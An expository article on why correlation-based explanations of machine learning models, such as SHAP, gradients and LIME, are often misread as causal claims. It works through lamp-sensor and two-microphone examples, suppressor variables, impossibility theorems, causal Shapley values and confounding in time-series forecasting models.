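# Correlation-Based Explanations, Causal Claims and Experiments on Physical Systems

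## Correlation, intervention and mechanism

Causal inference is the study of how changing one thing affects another. A machine learning model, such as a neural network that predicts equipment failures, typically learns regularities in its training data, which can support excellent predictions whether or not they reflect causes. The common tools for explaining such a model trace an output back to the inputs it depended on. A causal claim concerns what would happen if someone changed one of those inputs. People often read these explanations as causal claims, and sometimes they are badly wrong.

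An engineer who logs a factory's sensors for a year without touching the controls collects observational data, meaning data recorded without anyone setting the variables. If she turns a dial and logs what follows, she collects interventional data, because she set or disturbed at least one variable herself. The important difference is what determined each variable's value. In the year's log, a high furnace temperature had its usual causes, which may also have affected the product by other routes. Once the engineer sets the temperature, those causes no longer determine it. Setting a variable X to a value x is written do(X = x), a notation that the computer scientist Judea Pearl made standard.

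Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, use two dice to illustrate how observing a value differs from setting it. An observer sees only the sum and the difference of the dice. If the sum is 2, both dice show a one, so the difference is certainly 0. If the observer instead writes down 2 as the sum whatever the dice show, the probability that the difference is 0 is still 1/6, because writing down a number doesn't change the dice.

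### Equations and arrows

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one per variable, that specify how each variable is produced from its direct causes and noise, which covers everything the model leaves out. The terms on the right-hand side of each equation produce the variable on the left. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, use a job-training programme as their running example. Education and motivation influence who enrols, and education, motivation and enrolment together influence who finds work. The equations look like ordinary regressions, but an extra rule for interventions makes them structural. To represent a world in which an official assigns everyone to the programme, the modeller replaces the equation for enrolment with the value "enrolled" and leaves the other equations unchanged.

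Each equation thus describes a mechanism, the process by which a cause produces its effect. The rule works only if interfering with one mechanism leaves the others unchanged. Wang and colleagues call this assumption autonomy and warn that it can fail. For example, treating a patient may change how the patient behaves or how the clinic measures the outcome. Autonomy can also fail in physical equipment, such as when a dimmer changes a lamp's brightness but also warms the sensor next to it.

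A causal graph keeps the arrows and drops the formulas: it has an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. A missing arrow is a real commitment, since it rules out a direct effect. With three variables, three patterns matter:

- In a chain, X → M → Y, the effect of X reaches Y through M.
- In a fork, X ← M → Y, the variable M is a confounder, a common cause that makes X and Y correlate even if neither affects the other.
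- In a collider, X → M ← Y, the two arrows meet at M.

In the chain and the fork, X and Y correlate, but the correlation disappears among cases that share the same value of M. In a collider, X and Y are unrelated but become correlated once M is held constant. Two dice fall independently, for example, but among throws that add up to seven, the value of one die determines the value of the other. Holding a variable constant can therefore remove a misleading correlation or create one, depending on the direction of the arrows, and an analyst who "controls for everything" will sooner or later control for a collider. The chain and the fork produce the same pattern of correlations and independences, so that pattern alone cannot distinguish them, even though X has no effect on Y in the fork.

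### A lamp and a sensor

Take a supply voltage Z that drives a lamp's brightness X. The lamp shines on a sensor with reading Y, and the same voltage also disturbs the sensor's electronics. With every quantity measured as a deviation from its average, the equations are

X = Z + u

Y = X + Z + e

where Z, u and e are independent, Gaussian (bell-shaped) and of variance 1. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Y = 2Z + u + e. The variance of X is therefore 2, the variance of Y is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, and their covariance is 2 + 1 = 3.

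The slope from regressing Y on X is the covariance divided by the variance of X, which is 3/2. In the log, a lamp that is one unit brighter goes with a reading 1.5 units higher on average. Setting the brightness with do(X = x) removes the first equation and changes the second to Y = x + Z + e. Z still averages zero whatever x is, so each unit of brightness adds exactly 1 to the average reading. The extra half unit in the log comes from the voltage. Half the variance of X is due to Z, so a lamp that is one unit brighter has, on average, a voltage half a unit higher, which directly adds half a unit to the reading.

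If the log includes the voltage, a regression of Y on both X and Z solves the problem and gives X a coefficient of 1. This is the simplest form of back-door adjustment, which compares cases with the same values of variables that block all confounding paths.

Confounding inflated the effect by half here, but it can also reverse an effect. Bareinboim and colleagues describe an invented population in which doctors prescribe a drug mainly to patients with high blood pressure, and only people with a natural resistance to the disease have high blood pressure. Of those who took the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who did not, so the drug appears strongly beneficial. Yet if everyone were given the drug, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody were. The drug harms people who lack the resistance, but doctors rarely prescribe it to them.

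### The same data from a different machine

Now hide the voltage, so that the log holds only brightness and readings, and consider a rival account of the equipment in which the lamp has no effect on the sensor whatever:

X = √1.8·Z′ + u′

Y = √5·Z′ + e′

Z′ is a hidden common cause with variance 1, and the noise terms u′ and e′ have variances 0.2 and 1. The variance of X is 1.8 + 0.2 = 2, the variance of Y is 5 + 1 = 6, and their covariance is √1.8 × √5 = √9 = 3. These are the same three values as before, and for Gaussian variables with mean zero they determine the whole joint distribution. Recorded data from the two machines would therefore be statistically identical, and collecting more of it would not help tell them apart. Yet turning up the lamp by one unit raises the reading by 1 in one machine and has no effect in the other.

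Other models also fit the log. If X = (5/√13)·Z″ + u″ and Y = −X + √13·Z″ + e″, with noise variances 1/13 and 1, the same three numbers result, but a brighter lamp lowers the reading. The numbers are also the same if the sensor drives the lamp, with X = Y/2 plus noise of variance 0.5. With a suitable hidden cause, an effect of any size, positive or negative, can fit the log.

The Gaussian noise in the example makes the model harder to recover from observational data than it is in some real cases. Ibeling and Icard (2021) recall in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* that observational data determine the full model if all the equations are linear, the noise is not Gaussian and no hidden variable affects two others. But those assumptions have to come from outside the logbook, and the last one is false here because the unlogged voltage affects two other variables.

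### Three kinds of question

Pearl sorted questions about a system into three levels, often called the ladder of causation. The first level, association, concerns what one variable indicates about another. The second, intervention, concerns what would happen if a variable were set to a chosen value. The third, counterfactuals, concerns how a particular past case would have turned out, given what happened, if one thing had been different.

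A structural causal model can be used to answer questions at all three levels. Calculating a counterfactual takes three steps. Suppose that at some moment the brightness was 2 and the reading was 5. In the first lamp model, Z + e must then have been 3. If we keep that value, change the brightness to 1 and recompute, we find that the reading would have been 4. In the rival model, brightness has no effect on the reading, so the reading would still have been 5.

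| Question about a brightness of 1 | First model | Rival model |
|---|---|---|
| Association: what reading goes with it in the log, on average? | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Intervention: what reading follows, on average, if someone sets it? | 1 | 0 |
| Counterfactual: brightness was 2 and the reading 5; what if brightness had been 1? | 4 | 5 |

The second and third levels are easy to confuse because both involve a "what if". Wang and colleagues borrow an example to separate them. Someone offers you $10,000 for calling a coin flip correctly, and you call heads and lose. Calling heads has the same expected payoff as calling tails, so intervening on the call has an expected effect of zero. But given that the coin landed tails, calling tails would have won you $10,000.

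Experiments cannot always show what would have happened to an individual under a different treatment. Bareinboim and colleagues describe two possible worlds in which a randomised trial finds that half the patients survive with a treatment and half survive without it. In one world, the treatment has no effect on anyone, while in the other it saves the half who would have died and kills the half who would have lived. A patient who took the treatment and died would have died anyway in the first world, but would have lived without it in the second. No trial can distinguish these worlds, because no patient can both take the treatment and go without it.

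### The causal hierarchy theorem

The lamp illustrates the normal situation. In their causal hierarchy theorem, Bareinboim and colleagues proved that for almost every structural causal model, complete knowledge at one level of the hierarchy leaves some questions at the next level open. "Almost every" here means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has probability zero of being an exception. For the step from observation to intervention, there are no exceptions. Whatever the true model is, some other model matches it on every observational fact but differs on the effect of some intervention. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright's older slogan for this was "no causes in, no causes out".

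The original theorem covers finitely many variables, each with finitely many values. Ibeling and Icard extended it to infinitely many variables. They also showed that no assumption that would in general let a scientist infer counterfactual probabilities from experimental ones can be verified statistically, even with unlimited ideal experiments. This holds even if the scientist knows the order in time of all the variables.

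Causal inference is still possible, but it requires assumptions as well as data. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) states that data without causal assumptions leave effects undetermined, and so do causal assumptions without data. For example, a diagram with an arrow from lamp to sensor does not give the size of the lamp's effect. The same limits hold for systems that act repeatedly. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates this with decision problems in which two environments generate identical passive records but respond differently to actions. Two environments can also respond identically to actions but generate different passive records.

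*The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) quantifies how much information about interventions can be missing from observational data. It considers systems like a panel of indicator lights in which one light follows a fair coin and every other light copies some light upstream of it. With ten lights, all are on half the time and all are off the other half, whichever light copies which. There are a billion possible wirings (nⁿ⁻¹ for n lights), and each gives different results when someone forces lights off one at a time, because turning off a light also turns off every light downstream of it. In a denser design, the missing information grows with the square of the number of variables, and no method that learns from observation alone can do better than blind guessing at the full set of intervention results, however long the record. These are worst cases that rely on perfect copying. When the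 noise terms are independent and every combination of values can occur, Emadi finds that knowing the causal graph supplies most of the missing information, leaving only a fixed amount however large the system is.

### Why a larger network does not help

Neural networks can approximate practically any function, but a big enough network with enough observational data will not necessarily find the true mechanisms. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) defines a neural causal model as a structural causal model in which each equation is a neural network and the noise is uniform between 0 and 1. It proves that for any structural causal model over variables with finitely many values, some neural causal model reproduces all of its observational, interventional and counterfactual answers. It also proves that the hierarchy theorem holds for neural causal models, so fitting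 the observational data perfectly almost never guarantees the right answers about interventions or counterfactuals.

The two results are compatible because many networks fit the data equally well. If a network is trained on the lamp log with the voltage hidden, the version that encodes the first machine has exactly the same error as the version that encodes the rival. Factors unrelated to the lamp, such as the starting weights, determine whether training produces one of these versions or a third. Adding data or parameters does not break the tie. Xia and colleagues' method breaks it with a causal graph supplied from outside. They restrict the search to networks that respect the graph, and their algorithm then determines whether the effect in question is identifiable, meaning that the available kind of data and the stated assumptions fix it uniquely.

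A network could also distinguish the two lamp machines if it were trained on data from interventions, in which someone had set the brightness. But by the same theorem, correct answers about every possible intervention almost never guarantee correct answers to counterfactual questions.

### Explaining a decision, finding a mechanism

Suppose an engineer trains an ordinary predictor on the lamp log. With enough data, it learns to output 1.5 times the brightness. For a brightness of 4 it outputs 6, and an explanation tool attributes all 6 to the brightness. This explanation is correct about the predictor, even causally, because changing the input to 5 changes the output to 7.5. But it overstates the lamp's effect on the sensor by 50% if the first model is true, and is entirely wrong about the sensor if the rival model is true.

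In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) chart such mistakes on a grid that separates causal from correlational relations, and the model from the world. The lamp predictor belongs where someone correctly identifies a cause inside the model but wrongly assumes it is also a cause in the world. In their own example, LIME, a tool that fits a simple approximation to a model around a single case, highlights the applicant's age in a loan decision. The highlighted feature would be the same whether age affects repayment, stands in for something else, or reflects an old lending bias that the model has absorbed.

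Identifying a mechanism also requires tracing the steps from cause to effect. *How can we trust opaque systems?*, a 2025 paper on explanation in AI, contrasts two ways to explain a rainbow. One is to deduce it from the laws of optics and the state of the atmosphere. The other, the causal-mechanistic way, is to trace the events from sunlight entering the raindrops to its refraction inside them. For the lamp, the equivalent explanation is that the voltage raises the brightness, the light strikes the sensor, and the voltage separately affects the sensor's electronics. An experimenter could test each step by intervening on it.

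Which mechanism matters depends on the outcome being explained. When a bank's software refuses an applicant, the software is the mechanism, and changing its inputs is a sensible way to investigate the refusal. But if the bank wants to know why borrowers like her default, the mechanism lies in their finances, which probing the software won't reveal. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, distinguishes the model's own causal structure from the world's, and argues that the true causal model is both necessary and sufficient for answering the standard questions of explainable AI. The sufficiency claim is less significant than it sounds, because Karimi defines a correct answer as one that matches the true causal model, but the distinction doesn't depend on that argument.

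The same problem arises inside a neural network. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, consider a language model that refuses certain requests. A researcher may find that activity in one layer predicts refusal very accurately. The prediction would be equally accurate if that layer had no influence on refusal, because an earlier layer could be driving both, as the voltage drives both the lamp and the sensor.

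## What feature attribution measures

Feature attribution gives each input a score for how much it contributed to a model's output. In the lamp example, brightness was the only input, so the explanation tool attributed the predictor's whole output to it. With several inputs, a method needs a rule for dividing the credit and a definition of what it means for an input to be missing. Methods differ in these choices, and their results often conflict. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks by Krishna and colleagues. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that both ranked the inputs identically.

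### How SHAP computes a score

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, is among the most widely used attribution methods. It uses a rule that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. In SHAP, the players are the model's inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for one case and its average output.

The calculation starts from a value function v(S), the output to expect when only the inputs in the set S are known. With nothing known, v is the average output. With everything known, it is the actual output. Now reveal the inputs one at a time and credit each with the change in v when it joins. That change usually depends on which inputs came before it, so SHAP averages over every possible order. For input i out of n, the score is

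φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The scores always add up to the output minus the average output, a property called completeness. Twenty inputs already have more than a million subsets, so in practice the software samples some of them.

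The formula does not specify the value function v. A trained model needs a number for every input, including the "missing" ones, and there are two common ways to supply them. The marginal value function draws the missing inputs from the data without regard to the known ones and averages the model's outputs. The conditional value function does the same but draws only from cases that share the known values. The two functions are equal if the inputs are independent.

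They disagree in a small example from *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025), which can be pictured as two microphones. The first picks up speech s plus a background hum d, so x1 = s + d. The second picks up only the hum, so x2 = d. The model recovers the speech exactly by computing x1 − x2 = s. Both s and d are Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1, and they are independent. When s = 1 and d = 2, the microphones read 3 and 2, and the model outputs 1.

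| Known inputs | Marginal v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x1 = 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| x2 = 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The marginal column replaces a missing input with its average, zero. In the conditional column, when the first reading, x1, is 3, the expected speech is 1.5, because speech accounts for half the variance of x1. The hum alone gives no information about the speech, so the entry for the hum alone is 0.

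Under the marginal value function, x1 adds 3 and x2 adds −2 in either order, so their scores are 3 and −2. Under the conditional value function, x1 adds 1.5 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, for a score of 1.25. The second microphone, x2, adds 0 if it comes first and −0.5 if it comes second, for a score of −0.25. Both value functions give x2 a nonzero score even though it is unrelated to the speech.

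### Two ways for an input to be missing

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional value function and approximated it with the marginal one, which is easier to compute. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that the marginal function is the right definition, and that it is a mistake to try to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional one more accurately.

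Their argument distinguishes a feature in the world from the number someone enters into the model. The hum in the room affects both microphones, but a person can type 3 for x1 without changing the value entered for x2. Typing the number is an intervention, do(x1 = 3), on the model's input. The other inputs keep their usual distribution, and averaging the model's output over that distribution gives exactly the marginal value function. This requires no causal graph of the world, only the fact that a model's inputs cause its output.

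Janzing and colleagues also show that the conditional version can give a nonzero score to a feature the model ignores. Suppose a model outputs x1 and ignores x2, in data where both are 0 or 1 with equal probability and always match. When both are 1, the output exceeds its average by 1/2. Conditional SHAP splits this evenly and gives x2 a score of 1/4, although changing x2 cannot change the output. Marginal SHAP gives x2 a score of zero.

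The same example shows a drawback of the marginal version. To compute it, the software has to give the model a 1 and a 0 together, a pair that never occurs in the data. A more complicated model might behave strangely on such a pair, and the scores would then partly reflect behaviour that no real case would produce. That may be acceptable to someone studying how the model works internally, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to understand the model's decisions about real cases.

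### Gradients, LIME and permutation importance

The simplest score is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one input changes slightly. Integrated gradients averages this rate along a straight line from a baseline, such as an all-black image, to the case being explained, then multiplies the average by the input's change from its baseline value. LIME samples points around the case, weights them by closeness, and fits a local approximation, usually a linear model, whose coefficients are the scores. Permutation importance scores an input across a whole dataset by shuffling that input's values among the cases and measuring how much the prediction error rises.

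All of these methods give the second microphone a nonzero score. The gradients are 1 for x1 and −1 for x2, and LIME gives scores in about the same proportion. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives 3 and −2, as does marginal SHAP. Shuffling x1 raises the mean squared error from 0 to 4, and shuffling x2 raises it from 0 to 2.

### Suppressor variables

The second microphone is a suppressor variable, an input unrelated to the target that helps prediction by cancelling noise in another input. Without x2, the best prediction of the speech is half of x1, with a mean squared error of 0.5 instead of 0. An optimal model therefore has to use x2.

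Suppressors are probably common. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model adjusts for age, and an explanation may then list age as important. A doctor could easily mistake age for a risk factor.

In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived the scores that different attribution methods would give for the best possible classifier on a two-class problem. One input carries the class signal plus noise, and the other carries only correlated noise. Gradients, integrated gradients, LIME, permutation importance and both versions of SHAP all credited the noise input, a suppressor, whenever the correlation was not zero. Keeping only the top-ranked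 inputs doesn't solve this, since the suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative input. The usual check on an explanation, deleting a high-scoring input to see whether accuracy drops, doesn't solve it either, because deleting a suppressor also lowers accuracy.

Four of the methods gave the suppressor a score of exactly zero, and all four use the correlations in the training data. One of them, Pattern, scores each input by its covariance with the model's output, which gives 1 and 0 for the microphones. Gjølbye and colleagues extended the idea to non-linear models by applying it in the neighbourhood of each case. In a test problem where the class depended on an interaction between two signals, LIME, SHAP and gradients all assigned substantial importance to a pure noise input, while their method assigned it almost none.

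These corrected scores do not measure how the output responds to each input. The second microphone gets 0 even though changing that input changes the output one for one. A single number cannot show both that the model uses x2 and that x2 is unrelated to speech. Haufe and colleagues want researchers to state which question they are trying to answer before they design a method. They propose a minimum requirement for many uses: an input should get a non-zero score only if it is statistically associated with the target. Suppose a hiring model puts weight on an applicant's sex. An auditor who sees only the score cannot tell whether the model uses sex to predict performance or to remove the influence of sex from another input, such as a biased test result.

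### Watermarks on cats and dogs

Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) found that an image classifier had learned to recognise horses partly by a photographer's watermark. An attribution method called layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) highlighted the watermark, and many people took this as evidence that such methods show what a model has learned. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tested that conclusion with controls that the original study lacked.

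They trained neural networks to tell cats from dogs in three settings, using 4,800 pictures of each animal. In the confounded setting, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark. In the balanced setting, half of each had one, so it carried no information about the animal. In the third setting, no training picture had one. The confounded networks learned to rely on the watermark. Their AUROC, the probability of ranking a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture, was 0.92 on similar test pictures but fell to 0.79 on pictures where the watermark was balanced.

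Clark and colleagues then ran five attribution methods, including integrated gradients, a gradient-based version of SHAP and two versions of LRP, on the same test pictures with and without the watermark. Methods that reveal what a network has learned should give the watermark far more credit in the confounded networks. In all three settings, the watermarked area got about twice the average credit when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent. The presence of the watermark explained 45–67% of the variation in this measure, while whether training had made the watermark informative or uninformative explained only 2–3%. Across all three settings, training explained 8–31%, but largely because networks that had never seen a watermark gave it the most credit.

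In that last result, the unfamiliar watermark may really have affected the networks, whose AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when watermarks appeared on half the test pictures. The scores could then be correct about the networks but useless for finding shortcuts. A second experiment is harder to explain this way. Clark and colleagues reversed the colour code, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels instead of bright ones, and retrained the networks. The pictures contained the same information and the networks were about as accurate, but adding the watermark now lowered the credit that the SHAP variant and one version of LRP gave that area. Those scores seem to depend heavily on the size of the pixel numbers. The experiments covered image classifiers and methods with default settings, so they don't show that scores for tabular data behave the same way.

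### Impossibility theorems

Attribution scores can be unreliable even when the only goal is to learn about the model. Suppose a loan applicant uses the sign of the SHAP score for income to predict whether reporting a higher income would raise the model's output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for sufficiently flexible models, this prediction can be no better than guessing.

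The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Linear means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input's score depends only on that input's function. The theorem applies to any rule that uses the scores to distinguish between any two ways the output might behave as one input varies near the case being explained, such as rising and falling. If the rule labels every rising model "rising" with probability at least 90%, it also labels some falling model "rising" with probability at least 90%.

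A model with one input shows why, because completeness then allows only one score, the output at the case minus the average output. This score is zero if the output at the case equals the average, even if the model rises steeply there, and positive if the output is above average, even if the model is flat around that point. The applicant's question is about small changes near the case, but the score compares the case with others far away. With more inputs, the proof works by keeping the model's behaviour near the case fixed and changing it elsewhere to produce any chosen score. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough to allow this.

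The theorem is about the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable on real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. They used each method's attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every test. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was near chance on images.

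They propose changing the input and rerunning the model many times. For ten inputs, and assuming a limit on how fast the output can change, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect at least 90% of the sensitivities that matter, with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs in the worst case, but each run directly tests how the output responds to a changed input. Masking parts of a robot policy's input relies on the same idea.

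The theorem does not apply to linear models, which SHAP describes correctly. People misread the microphone scores, as they did the lamp predictor's, by taking a correct description of the model as a fact about the world. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves another impossibility result, which requires only very simple functions and one group of correlated inputs, and a positive result for methods that score groups of inputs together.

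### Adding a causal graph

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) tried to make SHAP reflect causes in the world. *Causal Shapley Values* keeps the Shapley formula but defines v(S) as the average output if someone set the real features in S and every feature downstream of them responded as it would in the world. Janzing and colleagues, by contrast, intervene only on the numbers entered into the model.

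The causal Shapley values depend on the causal graph. With two microphones, the hum is a hidden common cause, and adjusting one microphone's reading does not change the other's. The values are then 3 and −2, as in the marginal version. If instead x2 is the hum source itself, turning it up also raises x1. The two changes cancel in x1 − x2, so v is 0 when only x2 is set, and the values become 2 and −1. As with the two lamp machines, recorded data cannot show which case is true, or therefore which pair of scores is right.

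Heskes and colleagues also split each score into a direct effect, which leaves the distribution of the other features unchanged, and an indirect effect through features downstream. In the second case, the −1 for x2 consists of a direct effect of −2 and an indirect effect of +1. The total is not zero, even though turning up the hum source has no effect on the output, because the formula also averages over the order in which x1 is fixed first. An asymmetric version counts only orders in which causes come before their effects, and gives 1 to x1 and 0 to x2. These scores look better here, but asymmetric scores can change when the analyst adds an arrow of zero strength to the causal graph. In an example from Heskes and colleagues, adding such an arrow between two independent inputs changes their scores from 1/4 each to 0 and 1/2.

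Their practical example is a model of bike rentals in Washington, D.C. On 10 October and 3 December 2012 the temperature was about 13°C, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Marginal SHAP gives similar explanations for both predictions, attributing them mostly to temperature. But 13°C is cool for October and warm for December. Causal Shapley values reflect this by also giving credit to the season, which affects the temperature.

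The method needs only a partial order of the features, such as season before weather, rather than a complete graph. The analyst supplies this order and states whether features at the same level are correlated because of a hidden common cause or because they influence one another. These are still assumptions from outside the data. The scores also still explain the *prediction*, so x1 and x2 have non-zero causal Shapley values in both versions of the hum example, though neither affects the speech.

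*Causal SHAP*, by Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025), estimates the graph from the data. It uses the PC algorithm, which starts with a link between every pair of variables, removes the links that tests of independence rule out, and assigns directions to the rest where it can. A second algorithm estimates the strength of each directed link. Causal SHAP then weights each input's score by its share of the estimated total effect on the target and rescales the scores so that they add up. The method assumes that no hidden variable, such as the lamp's unlogged voltage, influences the data.

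In a simulated dataset where smoking and stress raised both cancer risk and coffee drinking, the PC algorithm recovered the correct causal graph. Causal SHAP gave coffee a score of zero, while a standard version of SHAP gave it 1.95. Zero is correct as a statement about whether coffee causes cancer in the simulation, but it could badly misdescribe the model, because Causal SHAP gives zero to any input with no causal path to the target, however heavily the model relies on it. On two medical datasets the improvement was tiny. For irritable bowel syndrome, the AUROC was 0.8594, against 0.8589 for the best alternative, with a standard deviation of about 0.02. The test also measured how well the top-scoring inputs predict the target, and an input can predict well without being a cause.

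Another difficulty is that the formula is undefined in the microphone example. Speech affects x1, but neither microphone affects speech, so a correct graph contains no path from either input to the target. Both weights would be zero, and the formula would divide zero by zero. When a model predicts causes from their effects, as many diagnostic models do, its inputs don't affect the target, so there is no causal credit to assign to them.

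### What a model can teach about the world

Much of this criticism concerns what people infer from the scores. The marginal scores of 3 and −2 describe x1 − x2 exactly, and an engineer who relied on them would correctly keep the second microphone. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer may only want to know which inputs a model uses, to drop the rest. Scientists usually want to learn about the thing the model predicts, and philosophers disagree about whether they can.

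The philosopher Emily Sullivan argued in 2020 that scientists can learn about the world from machine learning models if they can assess the link between the model and the phenomenon. She was responding to the argument that such models are good only for prediction because their parameters don't stand for anything. She called doubt about the link "link uncertainty". On her view, the evidence that matters is about the link, so looking inside the model is not enough.

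Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning*, try to specify the link. They distinguish auditing a model from drawing scientific conclusions with it, and complain that most explanation methods don't separate the two. In their example, a researcher studies school grades in Portugal. In a simple linear model, each extra point in Portuguese goes with 0.77 more points in mathematics (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.91), so the coefficient stands for something in the world. A neural network with more inputs reduces the mean squared error from 16.0 to 8.9, but none of its thousands of weights has such a meaning.

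Their solution is to treat the whole network as an estimate of how grades depend on the inputs. The researcher starts with a question about the students, such as the average mathematics grade among those with a given Portuguese grade. She then checks that a good enough model could answer it, computes the answer from the network, and estimates the uncertainty. For the microphones, the same approach gives an expected speech value of 1.5 given that x1 is 3, and 0 given any value of x2. Both are facts about speech, and both appear in the conditional column of the table above. This suggests that conditional SHAP is a poor guide to the world because of its next step, averaging over feature orders.

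Freiesleben and colleagues argue that, without further assumptions, such results show only associations. Good study habits, for example, could raise grades in both subjects even if extra Portuguese lessons did nothing for mathematics. They make this argument in reply to another philosopher, David Watson, who had treated such results as causal.

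## Asking a predictive model what an action would do

In the 1990s, researchers trained several models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The plan was to admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones at home. One model consisted of readable rules, and according to one of them, asthma lowered the risk of death. Rich Caruana and colleagues explained in 2015 that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The rule predicted well as long as hospitals kept doing this, but using it to send asthma patients home would have removed the treatment that made it true. The most accurate model was a neural network, but the researchers judged it too risky to use on patients because it could have learned the same pattern, and others like it, without anyone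 noticing.

A what-if query is a question about how an outcome would change if someone set an input differently. The simplest way to put one to a predictive model is to change the input and compare the model's outputs before and after. The difference matches the real effect only if cases with different values of that input are otherwise alike, or if the model correctly accounts for how they differ.

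### Bugs that seem to keep customers

SHAP's documentation includes a warning about this, *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, by Dillon, LaRiviere, SHAP co-developer Scott Lundberg and colleagues. They simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription service, so they knew every true effect, and trained a model to predict who would renew. SHAP ranked discounts, advertising and reported bugs as the three most important inputs, but the relationships the model learned between these inputs and renewal did not match their true effects.

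| Input | Pattern in the model | True effect on renewal | Source of the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | More reports, more renewals | None | Customers who need the product report more bugs |
| Discount | Larger discount, fewer renewals | Small increase | Sales staff offer discounts to customers who seem uninterested |
| Advertising | More spending, more renewals | None | Spending follows heavy use and recent upgrades, which do raise renewals |
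| Sales calls | Increase, but too small | Increase | Calls lead to other interactions, which get part of the credit |
| Local economy | Increase | Increase | Nothing else in the simulation influences the economy |

A manager would probably notice that adding bugs won't help keep customers. The advertising result is more dangerous because it looks sensible. It is also easier to correct, since the data include the usage and upgrades that drive the spending, and adjusting for them removes the false effect. The customer's need for the product distorts the discount result, but that need is not in the data, so Dillon and colleagues still estimated a large negative effect of discounts after adjusting for everything else.

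The choice of cases can matter as much as the choice of variables. *Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Carriero, de Hond and colleagues, 2025) simulated hospital patients and trained a model to diagnose kidney disease, which it did fairly well (AUROC 0.80). SHAP ranked insulin prescriptions highest, although insulin had no effect on the disease in the simulation. Diabetes, which was not among the model's inputs, caused both the prescriptions and the disease. The model also associated greater age with lower risk, the reverse of the true effect. This happened because age and kidney disease each made a hospital stay more likely, so restricting the data to hospital patients held a collider, hospitalization, constant.

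### Why more accurate prediction does not help

In the lamp example, training the model to predict better moves it away from the true effect. The best predictor from brightness alone has a slope of 1.5 and a mean squared error of 1.5, while a predictor that used the true effect of 1 as its slope would have an error of 2.

Bai (2026), in *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions*, proves a general version of this for forecasting. A forecaster receives a record of past values and a planned future path for some control, such as a price or a dose. Suppose it makes the best possible predictions for observational data. If a user raises the planned path and compares the two forecasts, then

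difference between forecasts = true effect of the change + confounding term

The confounding term disappears if the variables the forecaster uses block every confounding path between the control and the outcome. Otherwise it generally remains, whatever the network's architecture. Bai concludes that the remedy is either to supply the confounders and get the model to use them properly, or to change the training data.

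This matters for time-series foundation models, large networks trained on many series so they can forecast a new one without further training. Bai tested four that accept planned controls: Amazon's Chronos-2, Google's TimesFM-2.5, TabPFN-TS and TiRex-2. Bai preregistered the audit, fixing the tests and the thresholds for classifying the results before running any models.

### The confounding gap

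Most of the audit used simulated series in which a common cause Z influences both the control X and the outcome Y:

Zₜ = 0.6 Zₜ₋₁ + noise

Xₜ = 0.5 Xₜ₋₁ + α Zₜ₋₁ + noise

Yₜ = 0.5 Yₜ₋₁ + β Xₜ + γ Zₜ₋₁ + noise

The immediate effect of X on Y is β, which is 1 in most of the tests. When α and γ are both above zero, Z is a confounder. Setting α to zero removes Z's effect on X, as choosing X at random would in an experiment.

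Each model received a record of 512 steps and made two forecasts, one with a given future path for X and one with that path raised by one standard deviation. Dividing the difference between the forecasts at the first step by the size of the change gives the model's estimate of the effect. The confounding gap is the average estimate from observational records minus the average estimate from randomised records, with everything else the same. A model that estimates the effect correctly from both kinds of record has a gap of zero.

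On nine combinations with substantial confounding, for example, Chronos-2 estimated an effect of 1.72 from observational records and 0.75 from randomised ones, a gap of almost 1. The true effect was 1 in both cases, but calculating the gap does not require knowing it. A gap of zero is not enough to show that a model is right, because a model that ignores X would also have a gap of zero. TimesFM-2.5 ignores X when used without the add-on regression layer that lets it take in controls.

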